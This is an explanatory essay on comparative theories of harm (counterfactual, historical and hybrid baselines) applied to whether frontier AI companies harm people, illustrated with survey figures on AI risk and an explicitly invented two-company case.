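# Counterfactual and historical baselines for judging whether AI development harms people

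## What a harm baseline is and what depends on it

A harm baseline is the state of affairs with which we compare a person's condition to decide whether something has harmed them. When we say that a fall harmed a cyclist, we mean that she is worse off than in some other state, which is the baseline. Philosophers call theories of this kind comparative accounts of harm. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* gives their common form, which is that an act or event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than in the contrast case (the baseline).

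Most of the time nobody has to choose a baseline, because the candidates all give the same result. Immerman imagines that his cat scratches him when it would otherwise have watched the birds through the window. He is worse off than he was a minute earlier, and also worse off than if the cat had watched the birds, so the scratch is a harm on both comparisons. The choice matters when the comparisons give different results. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) sets out the main rival accounts. One compares a person's condition with what it would otherwise have been, another compares it with what it was before, and a third makes no comparison and considers only whether the person is badly off.

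Different baselines can give different answers about whether developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, harms people. The companies that build these systems may expose everyone to a risk of death, but the same systems may cure diseases that would have killed many of the people at risk. If one company stops, a competitor may do the work instead. Two people can therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about whether a company harms anyone, because they compare its actions with different baselines.

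### Wellbeing, harm and wrong

"Worse off" refers to wellbeing, which in philosophy means what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is merely useful to them or morally admirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division into hedonist theories (wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain), desire theories (wellbeing is getting what one wants) and objective list theories (certain things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them). A person's wellbeing at a given moment may differ from their wellbeing over a whole life, since a good life can contain a dreadful year.

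A theory of harm should not presuppose a particular view of wellbeing. *Harm* (Rabenberg, 2015) adopts this criterion from a list by the philosopher Ben Bradley. Simple examples can then use years of remaining life as a stand-in for wellbeing, assuming those years are worth living. This measure is crude because it ignores how well the years go, but on any of the usual theories of wellbeing, an early death is normally a great loss to the person who dies.

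Bradley also asks that a theory of harm not assume that harming is wrong. Harm concerns how a person fares, while wrong concerns whether someone has treated them as they should not. Rabenberg illustrates the difference with a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. If she mislays the money, she suffers a small harm, but nobody has wronged her. If a thief takes it, she suffers the same harm and is also wronged. The example comes from Seana Shiffrin, who denies that the accidental loss harms the billionaire at all. Someone who injures an attacker in self-defence does harm without doing wrong, and Rabenberg is willing to say that every political system harms some people, perhaps justifiably. An intruder who looks round an empty house and leaves no trace, by contrast, wrongs the owner but may not make her worse off. So whether an AI company harms people does not by itself settle whether it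 acts wrongly.

A single act can also be bad for a person in one way and good in another. Bradley calls an event an overall harm if it is harmful on balance, and a *pro tanto* harm if it has some harmful feature. In Immerman's example, a distracted driver is about to hit you, I push you clear, and you fall and skin your knee. The push is a *pro tanto* harm because it injures your knee, but it benefits you overall because it saves your life. Most of the literature on baselines is about overall harm. Rabenberg, however, thinks that the everyday word is closer to the *pro tanto* sense, and the two senses are easy to confuse. If a woman lost her job to an AI system that later cured her cancer, one speaker could truthfully say that the system harmed her, in the *pro tanto* sense, and another that it did not, in the overall sense.

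Harm is also always harm to a particular person. As Immerman observes, a candidate who makes a devastating point in a debate helps herself and harms her opponent by the same act. A rise in average lifespan therefore cannot show that an act harmed nobody, so one has to consider each person separately.

When an act's effects are uncertain, we can judge whether it harms someone either before or after the outcome is known. An *ex ante* judgement is based on people's prospects beforehand, and an *ex post* judgement is based on the outcome itself. Suppose an operation kills one patient in a hundred and gives the rest thirty more years, where each could have expected ten without it. *Ex ante*, the operation is good for every patient, because a 99% chance of thirty years is worth 29.7 years on average, nearly three times what they could expect without it. *Ex post*, a patient who dies on the table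 has lost ten years, even though the operation was good for that patient *ex ante*. An act that causes a death is still a killing even if the death was not certain beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of a poisoner who adds small doses to her victim's meals, with a 20% chance that the poison will not work. If the victim dies, she has killed him.

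### Why harm calls for a defence

Calling an act harmful describes how someone fares, but it also affects who has to justify their conduct. The philosopher Fiona Woollard gives an example in her 3:16 AM interview, *on doing and allowing harm*. She has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, and although the training would be hard, on balance it would leave her healthier and happier. Yet nobody is entitled to demand that she justify staying at home, or to blame her for it. If she tripped another runner, people would be entitled to demand a justification. People presume that an act that harms someone is wrong until the agent defends it, but they usually make no such presumption about a failure to help. The burden of justification is the duty to give that defence.

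Warren Quinn explains the difference in terms of rights. He holds that our right against others doing us harm is stronger than our right against their allowing it, meaning that it takes much weightier considerations to override. He compares the right to privacy at home, which the police can override more easily than an ordinary citizen can. An unjustified break-in by the police is still at least as bad as one by a neighbour, so an act that is easier to justify is not necessarily less bad when it is unjustified.

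That lets Quinn answer a well-known pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones, who planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks the two behave equally badly and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Quinn can accept the judgement but reject the conclusion. Even if killing requires more justification than letting die, these cases would not reveal the difference, because neither man has any justification.

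Consequentialists judge acts by their results and hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. They have little use for a presumption against harming, and the choice of baseline matters less to them, since an agent should compare all the available options and take the best. Frances Kamm offers a case against this view. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it towards a different five. If harming needed no more justification than failing to save, the bystander could do either. Kamm thinks it is clear that the bystander must leave the trolley alone. The example supports only the modest claim that harming people needs a reason that equal numbers do not supply. It does not show how strong that reason must be.

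The presumption also has exceptions on the other side. A parent who does not feed her child is as blameworthy as most attackers. But it usually matters a good deal whether an act counts as harming or as failing to help, and the baseline can settle which. For example, delaying a cure makes a patient worse off compared with a state in which she already has it, but no worse off compared with her present illness. People who want to build AI quickly and people who want to restrict it therefore each have a motive to choose a baseline that makes the other side's actions count as harm.

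### Disputed risks and the burden of proof

Catastrophe risk from frontier AI is the chance that these systems will cause death or loss of human control on an enormous scale, but researchers set different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and forecasters disagreed partly about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules in time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a much lower threshold of around a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses. AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers about human extinction or "similarly permanent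 and severe disempowerment". In its December 2024 survey, the median answer was 10% and the mean about 18%, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the danger of an unstoppable takeover overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and all these numbers are opinions about something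 without precedent, so they are poor evidence for any particular figure, though good evidence that informed people disagree.

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence when the facts are in dispute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, places it on those who predict extinction when she insists, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims must be falsifiable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which evidence about the risks emerges slowly, early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Both points concern what to believe and how much one must know before acting.

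The burden of justification is separate from the burden of proof and can remain after every dispute about evidence is settled. A motorist and a cyclist may agree that overtaking on a certain bend carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the cyclist, but the motorist still has to justify overtaking. The two burdens can also fall on different parties. A critic might have to show that an AI system is dangerous, and the company might then have to show why it may impose that danger on people who never agreed to it. Confusing the two burdens encourages bad arguments. A company may cite the lack of proof of danger as a reason to build, and a critic may cite the company's duty to justify itself as evidence that the danger is large.

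### A case with invented figures

An imaginary case can set aside the factual dispute. All its figures are invented, not estimates of real quantities, and everyone in the story accepts them.

A woman with no connection to the AI industry can expect 40 more years of life if nobody ever builds a certain powerful system. Company A is ready to build it. If it does, there is a 10% chance that the system kills her at once, and otherwise the medicine it makes possible gives her 60 more years. If A abstains, company B builds the system instead, with the same benefits and a 12% risk. If both companies wait ten years, she is certain to survive the wait, and the risk falls to 2%. If the system doesn't kill her then, she still lives 60 years from today.

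| What happens | Chance that the system kills her | Years from today if it does not | Expected years from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | none | 40 | 40 |
| A builds now | 10% | 60 | 54 |
| A abstains and B builds now | 12% | 60 | 52.8 |
| Both wait ten years before building | 2%, in ten years' time | 60 | 59 |

Each expected figure is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If A builds, she has a 90% chance of 60 years, which gives 54 expected years. If B builds, she has an 88% chance of 60 years, which gives 52.8. If both wait, she has ten certain years and then a 98% chance of 50 more, which gives 10 + 49 = 59.

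Now suppose that A builds. We can't say whether A harms the resident until we specify which state to compare A's conduct with, and whether to compare her prospects or her actual outcome. Her prospects are 14 years better than if nobody had built, 1.2 years better than if B had, and 5 years worse than if both had waited. These differences are all calculated correctly. A comparison with her condition the day before the launch doesn't fit the table. She was alive and well that day, and the launch gave her a one-in-ten chance of immediate death and a good chance of a longer life. If we compare outcomes instead, she ends up either 20 years better off or 40 years worse off than if nobody had built, and we know only the odds of how she would have fared under B.

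The table does not determine which baseline to use, but A alone can choose only between building and leaving B to build. The outcomes in which nobody builds or both wait also require B to hold back, and it is disputable whether an outcome that A could not have brought about alone can be the baseline for judging what A does.

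## The counterfactual account: worse off than one would have been

The most popular theory of harm is the counterfactual account, on which an act harms a person if they are worse off than they would have been had the agent not done it. Even the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, who argues against accounts of this kind, calls them the dominant ones, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). The account also gives the size of a harm:

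harm = wellbeing without the act − wellbeing with the act

The act harms the person only if the result is positive. If the result is negative, the act benefits the person by that amount, and if it is zero, the act does neither. For example, if a burglary leaves a man at 60 on some scale of wellbeing and he would otherwise have been at 70, it has harmed him by 10. The formula measures overall harm because the comparison includes all the act's effects on him, good and bad.

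### How the account developed

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks how much good each person does when several act together. A hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift and save them. I could join four others who are ready to stand on the platform, or save ten people elsewhere by myself. If each of five rescuers gets credit for an equal share of the miners, my share is twenty, and joining looks better than saving ten. But the other four would save the miners without me, so if I join them, the ten people die needlessly. Parfit concludes that the good I do is the difference my act makes. On this view, if only four rescuers were available, each would count as saving all hundred miners.

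The same reasoning applies to harm. On Parfit's view, a company has harmed people to the extent that they would have fared better if it had acted otherwise. A company with a fifth of the AI market has therefore not necessarily done a fifth of the industry's harm; it may have done none or all of it.

Joel Feinberg came to the subject through "wrongful life" suits, in which a severely disabled child claims damages from someone whose negligence led to the child's birth (*Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, 1986). His definition of harming has several moral conditions, including that the agent acted without justification and violated the victim's right. It also has a counterfactual condition, that the victim's interests are in a worse state than if the agent had not acted as he did. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, recounts Feinberg's example of a model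 who is wrongfully detained on the day of the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg thinks the detention harmed her, even though it left her no worse off than before, because she would otherwise have been much richer.

Later defenders mostly drop the moral conditions, since a falling boulder can harm someone as badly as an attacker can. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) answers five standard objections and holds that the comparison varies with context, as statements about what would have happened usually do. Feit (2023), in *Bad things*, defends the account and extends it to harms that several events cause together.

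### Separating the act from everything else

In a case Immerman calls Slow Decline, a patient's disease is making him steadily worse. A doctor treats him, and he keeps declining, but more slowly than he would have without the treatment. Suppose he was at 70 when the treatment began and is at 50 a year later. Without it, he would have fallen to 30. The formula gives 30 − 50 = −20, so the treatment benefited him by 20. If we compared him only with his earlier self, we would find a loss of 20 and blame the treatment for a decline the disease caused.

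Immerman points out that medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing patients who received a treatment with patients who did not. Both groups have the disease, so a difference between them can show the treatment's effect. The analogy with harm is imperfect, because a trial estimates an average effect and nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. We also can't observe a world without frontier AI development, so anyone who applies the account to an AI company has to use indirect evidence, such as what its rivals are building and how quickly they have caught up before, to estimate how people would have fared without the company.

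A good comparison holds fixed whatever is external to the act. Immerman treats the patient's disease as external because the treatment did not cause it and it would have persisted anyway. If the treatment caused a second illness, that illness would not be external, and the right baseline would be a patient with neither the treatment nor the second illness. Likewise, if company B would develop its system whatever company A did, B's project is external to A's decision. But if A's launch drew B into the field, the baseline for judging that launch must leave out B's project.

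Immerman argues that a comparison with the past gives the wrong result even if it counts only the changes that the act caused. His example is the case above, which he calls Near Accident, in which I push you clear of a car and you skin your knee. You were unhurt a moment earlier and my push caused the injury, so this comparison makes the push a harm. The counterfactual account avoids this result because it compares you with how you would have been if the car had hit you. Immerman adds that pushing someone clear of a car and pushing them for no good reason might have identical effects. The moral difference lies in what the driver would have done, so someone deciding how to act cannot ignore how other people will behave.

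### Why death harms the person who dies

Death is a hard case for a theory of harm, because the person who dies may not suffer and afterwards has no condition to compare with the earlier one. The counterfactual account avoids this difficulty by comparing two possible lives. Carlson (2018) explains in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* that if you die in an accident tomorrow and would otherwise have had a mostly good future, your life as a whole contains less wellbeing than it would have done. On this account, your death harms you by depriving you of that future.

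On this view, death at thirty is normally a greater harm than death at ninety, and death can be a benefit if the person's remaining life would have held only suffering. A catastrophe that killed everyone would harm a healthy child far more than a man with a week to live. It would harm the child almost as much if it were painless, because nearly all of her loss would be the years she would otherwise have lived.

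### Three comparisons for one AI company

The formula requires a figure for wellbeing without the act, and the invented case above gives three. If company A builds its system now, at a 10% risk, the woman can expect to live 54 more years. The table subtracts this figure from the number of years she could expect under each alternative.

| What happens if A does not build now | Her expected years | Harm: this figure minus 54 | Effect of A's building | Risk above which A's building would harm her |
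|---|---|---|---|---|
| B builds now | 52.8 | −1.2 | Benefit of 1.2 years | 12% |
| Nobody ever builds | 40 | −14 | Benefit of 14 years | 33.3% |
| Both wait ten years | 59 | 5 | Harm of 5 years | 1.7% |

The last column shows how much the choice of comparison matters. She lives 60 years if A's system does not kill her, so a risk of *p* gives her 60 × (1 − *p*) expected years. That is 40 years when *p* is one in three, and 59 when *p* is one in sixty. A 30% risk of immediate death therefore does not harm her *ex ante* if the alternative is that nobody ever builds, but even a 2% risk does if the alternative is a ten-year wait.

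A company that points to a less careful rival is relying on the baseline in the first row. A company that points only to the diseases its system will cure is relying on the second, and a campaigner who wants more time for safety research is relying on the third.

### Finding the closest alternative

Defenders of the account choose among such alternatives by picking the one most similar to what actually happened. In the version that Hanna (2015) states in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, an event harms someone overall if she would be better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. A possible world is a complete way that things might have gone, and closeness means similarity to the actual world. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed this treatment of counterfactuals. According to Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, philosophers agree on it to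 an unusual extent, but Hájek challenges it, and others doubt that the comparison always has a determinate answer.

Which world is closest depends on the details of the case. In one of Klocksiem's examples, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Hanna observes that if Archie changed his mind out of selfishness, his intention was probably unstable, and Jughead might not have got the hat even if Archie had not changed his mind at that moment. But if Archie kept it only because a pretentious fashion critic mocked it, the closest world may be one in which he ignores the critic and gives Jughead the hat.

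Similar details matter for company A. If B has the money, the computer chips and a launch date, the closest world in which A abstains is probably one in which B builds, and A has benefited the woman by 1.2 years. If the two companies were about to sign an agreement to wait and A walked out in order to build, the closest world is probably one in which both wait, and A has harmed her by 5 years. If only A had the means to build such a system, the closest world may be one in which nobody builds. So people who dispute whether A harms anyone may really be disputing how close the companies were to an agreement.

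The result also depends on why we imagine A abstaining. If its directors change their minds on the last day, B's plans need not change, but if a government has banned such systems, B has to stop too. As Hanna notes, Lewis held that we typically assume earlier events would have been the same even if later ones had been different. On that assumption, we should imagine the directors changing their minds rather than a ban, which leaves B free to build. But Lewis allowed that in some contexts there are good reasons to drop the assumption.

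Courts use a similar comparison in negligence cases. Robertson (2009) describes a test in which one imagines the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to make it non-negligent, changing nothing else, and asks whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury. This test too would leave B in place, but it differs from the simple counterfactual account because the corrected conduct might be building the system more carefully rather than not building it. Teng argues that private law should generally ask what would have happened without the wrong, but that courts may depart from this rule if they have a normative justification.

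Alastair Norcross thinks the right comparison depends on context, and *Some acts really harm* defends the standard account against him. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* also gives context a role. It proposes that each situation raises particular questions and that only some of the possible acts are relevant to them. This suggests that A's directors, deciding whether to launch, and legislators, deciding whether anyone may launch, could properly use different rows of the table.

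### Judging the industry as a group

Suppose A and B each say truthfully that the other would have built a system just as dangerous. Neither company makes the woman worse off than she would have been without that company, but her prospects would have been better if both had waited. Parfit thinks it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts in cases like this. He argues that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

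Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, one could add any bystander to the companies and the description would still fit. If both companies build and the alternative is a ten-year wait, the group is A and B, because neither could have secured the wait alone. The rule is harder to apply when only A builds and B stands ready to build. This is a case of preemption, where one cause brings about what another would have brought about anyway.

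Judging the companies together removes the first row of the table but leaves the other two. As a group, the companies benefit the woman if they would otherwise never have built the product, and harm her if they would otherwise have waited. Waiting seems the closer alternative, because companies that stopped racing would probably not give up a valuable product for good, but that is a judgement about these companies and doesn't follow from the account.

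Defenders also disagree about whether groups of acts can harm in this way. Feit accepts what he calls plural harm, in which two or more events together harm a person although none of them does so alone. *Plural harm* (2023) argues that his version is fatally flawed. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) would keep the requirement that harming makes a difference and give up plural harm.

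Even if these critics are right, there may be another ground for complaint. Parfit argues that consequentialists should ask not only whether someone did the best thing available to him alone, but also whether he belonged to a group that could have produced a better result. If he could have persuaded the others to act with him, he should have done so. In the original figures, building is the best A can do alone, but if A could have persuaded B to wait, it should have done that.

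### Choosing between futures

The counterfactual account is especially useful for policy because a government chooses between possible futures that all start from the same present. If we subtract the woman's present condition from her prospects under each option, we subtract the same amount every time, so the ranking of the options does not change. A legislature can tell which option is better for her only by comparing the possible futures with each other.

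The account needs care when nobody has yet done the act. Carlson asks whether escaping from a North Korean labour camp would benefit you. The relevant comparison is between escaping and staying in the camp, not between escaping and your actual life, since you are not in a camp. Similarly, to judge an AI system planned for 2035, we should ask how people would fare in 2035 without it. By then, other systems may have brought cures or dangers that do not exist today.

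Carlson also shows that labelling each option as a harm or a benefit can be misleading. Suppose you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting the first wins $1,000, hitting a thin ring around it wins $1,200, and hitting the second board wins $100. If you hit the first board, you would otherwise have hit the ring, but if you hit the second, you would otherwise have won nothing. On the counterfactual account, hitting the first board harms you and hitting the second benefits you, yet you have no reason to prefer the second. Carlson considers this a serious objection, because we should have reason to choose what benefits us over what harms us.

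The problem arises because each throw has its own baseline. Carlson discusses a revision on which an act harms someone if the agent could have done something else that would have left that person better off. He thinks the revision handles the choice of board but does not rescue the account for events that are not actions. A legislature choosing among laws can still follow the revision by comparing every option with the best one available.

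The best option depends on which companies the legislature can bind. If it can make both wait, the woman can have 59 expected years, and a law that lets A build now leaves her with 5 fewer. If B is abroad and would build anyway, she has 54 expected years if the legislature lets A build and 52.8 if it stops A, so stopping A leaves her 1.2 years worse off.

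## The historical account: worse off than before

The historical account, also called the temporal account, holds that a person suffers harm only if they, or one of their interests, are worse off than before. The counterfactual account instead compares possible futures. The historical account has few defenders. Zhou defends it in *What it means to suffer harm*, but calls it "the most unpopular account".

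The historical account separates harming someone from failing to benefit them, which is one reason to take it seriously. Suppose a neighbour wins the lottery, thinks about giving me half, and then keeps it all. I am much worse off than if she had shared, so by the counterfactual formula she has harmed me greatly. But I am no poorer than I was last week, and most people would not say she had harmed me. The historical account also seems to avoid the hardest question about company A, which is what company B would have done if A had abstained. We know how the woman was faring before the launch, whatever B's plans were.

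### Feinberg's two tests

Perry, a legal philosopher, argues for the historical account by criticising Feinberg. Feinberg contrasts his counterfactual test with a worsening test, on which an act harms someone if it leaves their interests in a worse condition than before. He relies on the counterfactual test because of cases like that of the model detained on the day of the Miss America pageant.

In Feinberg's harder version of the case, A's gang abducts the model the day before the pageant, and if it had not, C's gang would have done so independently. She would have missed the pageant either way, so she is no worse off than she would have been. Feinberg still thinks she is no worse off than before. The abduction therefore meets neither test, yet he finds it obvious that A's gang harmed her. So counting an act as harmful whenever it meets either test would not help.

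Perry answers that Feinberg has overlooked a loss. Before the abduction the model could enter the pageant, and afterwards she could not. Losing that option is a setback to her autonomy, and the missed prize is a further consequence. Perry gives this answer whether or not C's gang is waiting, and he does not think an agent must do something wrong to harm her. Someone who innocently told her the pageant was in Atlantic City when it was in Houston would also have harmed her if she went to the wrong city.

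However, it is hard to say how much such an option is worth. C's gang was waiting, so the model had little chance of reaching the stage even before A's gang took her, and one could argue that she had little left to lose. We can value her option more highly only if we ignore C's gang, and it isn't obvious why a description of her condition that day should leave out the people who were about to kidnap her.

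### The broken leg and the missed flight

In another of Feinberg's cases, a taxi driver taking a passenger to the airport drives carelessly and hits another car. The passenger breaks a leg and misses his flight, which crashes and kills everyone on board. If the driver had been careful, the passenger would have died, so on the counterfactual test the driver seems not to have harmed him.

Feinberg tries to avoid this result by considering only the time before the plane crashed. During that time the passenger would otherwise have been alive with a sound leg, so the driver harmed him. Feinberg thinks it fair to make the driver pay for the whole injury, because only a fluke made this period so short. Perry replies that the counterfactual account compares everything that happened with everything that would have happened, so it gives no reason to stop at the crash. If the saved life cancels out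 the broken leg, it does so from the moment the leg breaks, and the driver never harmed the passenger.

Perry's own explanation is simpler. The driver harmed the passenger because he broke a sound leg. Perry holds that an event harms someone only if one of their interests was at some level *n* and the event caused it to fall below *n*. He considers adding a counterfactual condition, under which a worsening that would have happened anyway would be only "protoharm". But he thinks that the ordinary concept of harm is minimal and that protoharm is harm. Whether the driver is responsible, and what he owes, are separate questions.

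Perry's condition is necessary for harm but not sufficient. A setback may be too slight to count, or it may affect only an interest that matters because it protects more basic ones. For example, I have an interest in your not trying to injure me, but Perry thinks you have not harmed me if you try and fail, and I suffer no fright or indignity. He says the same about exposing me to a risk of injury that never materialises.

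### Why interests stay separate

The saved life can cancel the broken leg only if we add a person's interests into a single total. Perry calls this "netting out" and rejects it. He discusses a rescuer who can save someone's life only by breaking her arm. Feinberg holds that the rescuer did not harm her, because the rescue outweighs the injury. Perry agrees with Shiffrin that the rescuer did harm her, but that saving her life may justify the harm. He could say the same about Immerman's case in which I push you clear of a car and you skin your knee.

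He argues that a person's interests are too varied to reduce to one. They include health, bodily integrity, freedom from pain, dignity, privacy and property, and he sees no good reason to think a single interest underlies them all. Even two injuries to different parts of the body usually count as two harms rather than one large one.

People do weigh such interests against each other, for instance when a patient accepts a painful operation to live longer. Perry can allow for this, because he objects to netting out only when we ask whether harm has occurred, and he can still count an act's benefits when we ask whether the harm was justified. If we netted out at the first step, someone who brought a large enough benefit would have no harm to justify. On Perry's view they have to show that the benefit justifies the harm, and it may then matter whether they could have achieved the benefit with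 less harm or asked permission.

### What the person who causes harm owes

Perry defines harm historically but thinks courts should often set compensation counterfactually. In 1880 the judge Lord Blackburn stated the general rule that damages should put the injured person in the position they would have been in without the wrong. Perry thinks this rule is roughly right because it is reasonable to consider whether the wrong left the victim worse off on the whole, though he admits that he would like a better justification. He thinks a rule that restored people to their earlier position would also make sense. Under Blackburn's rule, someone who burns down a house moments before lightning would have destroyed it has harmed the owner but may owe her almost nothing. Courts have been stricter when the other cause was also someone's wrongful act, which matters for an AI company whose rivals might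 have caused the same harm.

The taxi driver's case raises the separate question of whether a benefit should reduce the damages. Perry thinks it should not in this case, because the driver did not know the plane would crash and saved his passenger by coincidence. He concedes that one could make a respectable argument for the opposite view. Perry's reason would not apply to a company that built an AI system partly to develop medicines. If a woman lost her job because of the system and it later cured her cancer, the cure would not be a coincidence. A court that followed Perry could find that the company harmed her and still subtract something for the cure.

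### Suffering harm and causing it

Other defenders have had to explain how the historical account handles a decline with several causes. In the Slow Decline case, the patient ends the year worse off than he began it, although his doctor only helped him. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a causal version of the account, on which an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. He applies this to particular respects of being worse off, so an event can harm a person in one way and benefit them in another. On this definition the treatment does not harm the patient, because the disease caused his decline and the treatment only slowed it.

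Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about causes without committing himself to a theory of causation, and assumes only that simple counterfactual theories are false. But we often find out what a treatment causes by asking how patients fare without it, so the historical account depends on counterfactual questions more than it first appears to. Perry accepts that such questions may help establish what caused a change, but insists that whether the change was harmful depends on comparing before and after.

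Unruh instead distinguishes being in a harmed state from being harmed by someone, and uses the historical comparison only to identify harmed states. A patient whose health is failing suffers harm even if a drug has slowed the decline, but it does not follow that the doctor who gave her the drug harmed her. In her doctoral thesis, Unruh argues that behaviour can count as harming either because it makes a difference to a harmed state or because it causally contributes to one.

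Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg object that this view implies harm where there is none. Suppose that Cesar's wellbeing would stay at 0 without a pill, but the pill raises it to 10 for a while before it settles at 1. On this view he suffers harm because he is worse off than at his peak, although he has only gained by taking the pill. Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, accepts that the drop is a harm but denies that the pill causes it, just as a painkiller does not cause the headache that returns when it wears off. 本間 (Homma, 2026), in *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討*, a critical study of Unruh's account, replies that we could easily imagine a pill that causes both the rise and the fall. Unruh also suggests comparing Cesar's final state with his state before he took the pill, but this requires deciding which earlier date to use.

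### People who were never better off

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a person who has paraplegia because of a gene. This person was never better off than they are now, so the historical account seems to imply that they suffer no harm. Unruh lists this among the cases that critics have taken to refute the account.

Perry discusses a similar problem. Something done to a woman's body before she conceives causes her child to develop only one arm. The child seems to have suffered harm but never had a second arm to lose. Perry suggests, very tentatively, that a fetus has a natural potential to grow two arms, and that interfering with this potential worsens its condition. He realises the risk that we could say anyone who would have been better off had the potential to be, which would make every counterfactual loss a worsening. He therefore limits the idea to potentials that belong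 to a being's own nature, but he isn't sure how to develop it.

Unruh deals with such cases by combining the historical account with the non-comparative account, which says that to suffer harm is to be in a bad condition. On her hybrid account, a person suffers harm if their wellbeing is lower than it was before or if they are in a state of ill-being, meaning that their life goes badly rather than just less well than it might. A child born in constant pain suffers harm because they are in a state of ill-being. A brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points also suffers harm, because she has lost some of her wellbeing, even though she is not in a state of ill-being. Unruh says that in both cases something adversely affects the person's actual welfare, whereas someone who misses out on a benefit is only worse off than in an imagined alternative. Homma argues that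 this does not provide a unified explanation of harm.

Unruh also has her own reason for not combining losses over time with current wellbeing. Suppose that Ann's wellbeing has fallen from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. Subtracting Ann's loss of 10 from her current 5 gives −5, which would make her condition as bad as Bob's. Unruh finds this very implausible, so she keeps the two separate. As a first approximation, she suggests measuring a loss over time by multiplying its size by its duration, so a fall from 100 to 50 that lasts ten years is a harm of 500.

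Unruh's hybrid account would matter for people born after an AI disaster. They would have no earlier condition to compare with their present one, and a ruined economy would not interfere with a natural potential in Perry's sense. On Unruh's account, they would suffer harm if their lives went badly, but not if their lives went tolerably well from the start, even if they would have gone splendidly without the disaster.

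### Whether a dead person is worse off than before

Death is a serious difficulty for an account that has to cover catastrophes. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue that a dead person has no level of wellbeing, not even zero, so their wellbeing cannot be lower than it was before. If an assassin painlessly poisons a sleeping man, the man is never in a state of ill-being either, so even the hybrid account seems to imply that the assassin did him no harm. An AI system that instantly killed everyone would raise the same problem.

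One of Unruh's replies is to concede that, strictly speaking, death is not a harm but prevents the benefits of a longer life. She thinks we call it a harm partly because killing is such a grave wrong, and partly because people are entitled to their future. Homma objects that this concedes the point in dispute, since a theory of harm ought to explain why death is a harm. Unruh's reply also fails to explain why a young person who dies of a disease seems to suffer harm, although nobody has wronged them.

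Another reply draws on Thomson's suggestion that a person's present chances of good or ill are part of how well off they are now. On this view, a flourishing life that is about to end is worse than one that will continue, so the poisoned man becomes worse off while he is still alive. Homma compares him with a man to whom the assassin has mistakenly given a harmless drug. Both are sleeping in good health, and it is hard to believe that the poisoned man has less wellbeing at that moment. A simple hedonist could not accept that he has less, so this reply would tie the account to a particular theory of wellbeing.

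Unruh also considers adding death to the list of bad conditions, alongside disease and disability, as the philosopher Elizabeth Harman does. But Homma says that without a reason for including death, one could escape any counterexample by making the list longer. Adding death also conflicts with hedonism, because someone who dies painlessly never feels anything bad.

Thomson's suggestion seems to me the most promising for a defender of the historical account, since we would naturally say that a hiker who has unknowingly drunk a deadly poison is in a bad way. Perry might not need it, because he compares the condition of particular interests, and life is one of them. But he also describes harm as a fall from one level to another, without explaining what level a dead person's interest in life could have. The counterfactual account avoids this problem by comparing two whole lives.

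### Applying the account to company A

In the invented case, the woman is alive and well the day before A launches its system. The table compares her condition before and after the launch in several ways. In the entries where B would build, B would do so on the same day as A, with its 12% risk.

| What we compare | The day before | After A's launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years, if nobody else would build | 40 | 54 | Better |
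| Expected years, if B would build | 52.8 | 54 | Slightly better |
| Chance of surviving the launch, if nobody else would build | 100% | 90% | Worse |
| Chance of surviving the launch, if B would build | 88% | 90% | Slightly better |
| Her actual condition, if the system kills her | Alive and well | Dead | Worse, if death can be a worsening |
| Her actual condition, if it does not | Alive and well | Alive, with better medicine | Better |

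The "before" figures leave out A's own plans, since otherwise her prospects might not change at all when A carried them out. They include B's plans where B is ready to build. So if we count prospects as part of her present condition, as Thomson suggests, the historical account depends on what B would have done. It is independent of that only if we look at her actual condition, as in the last two rows.

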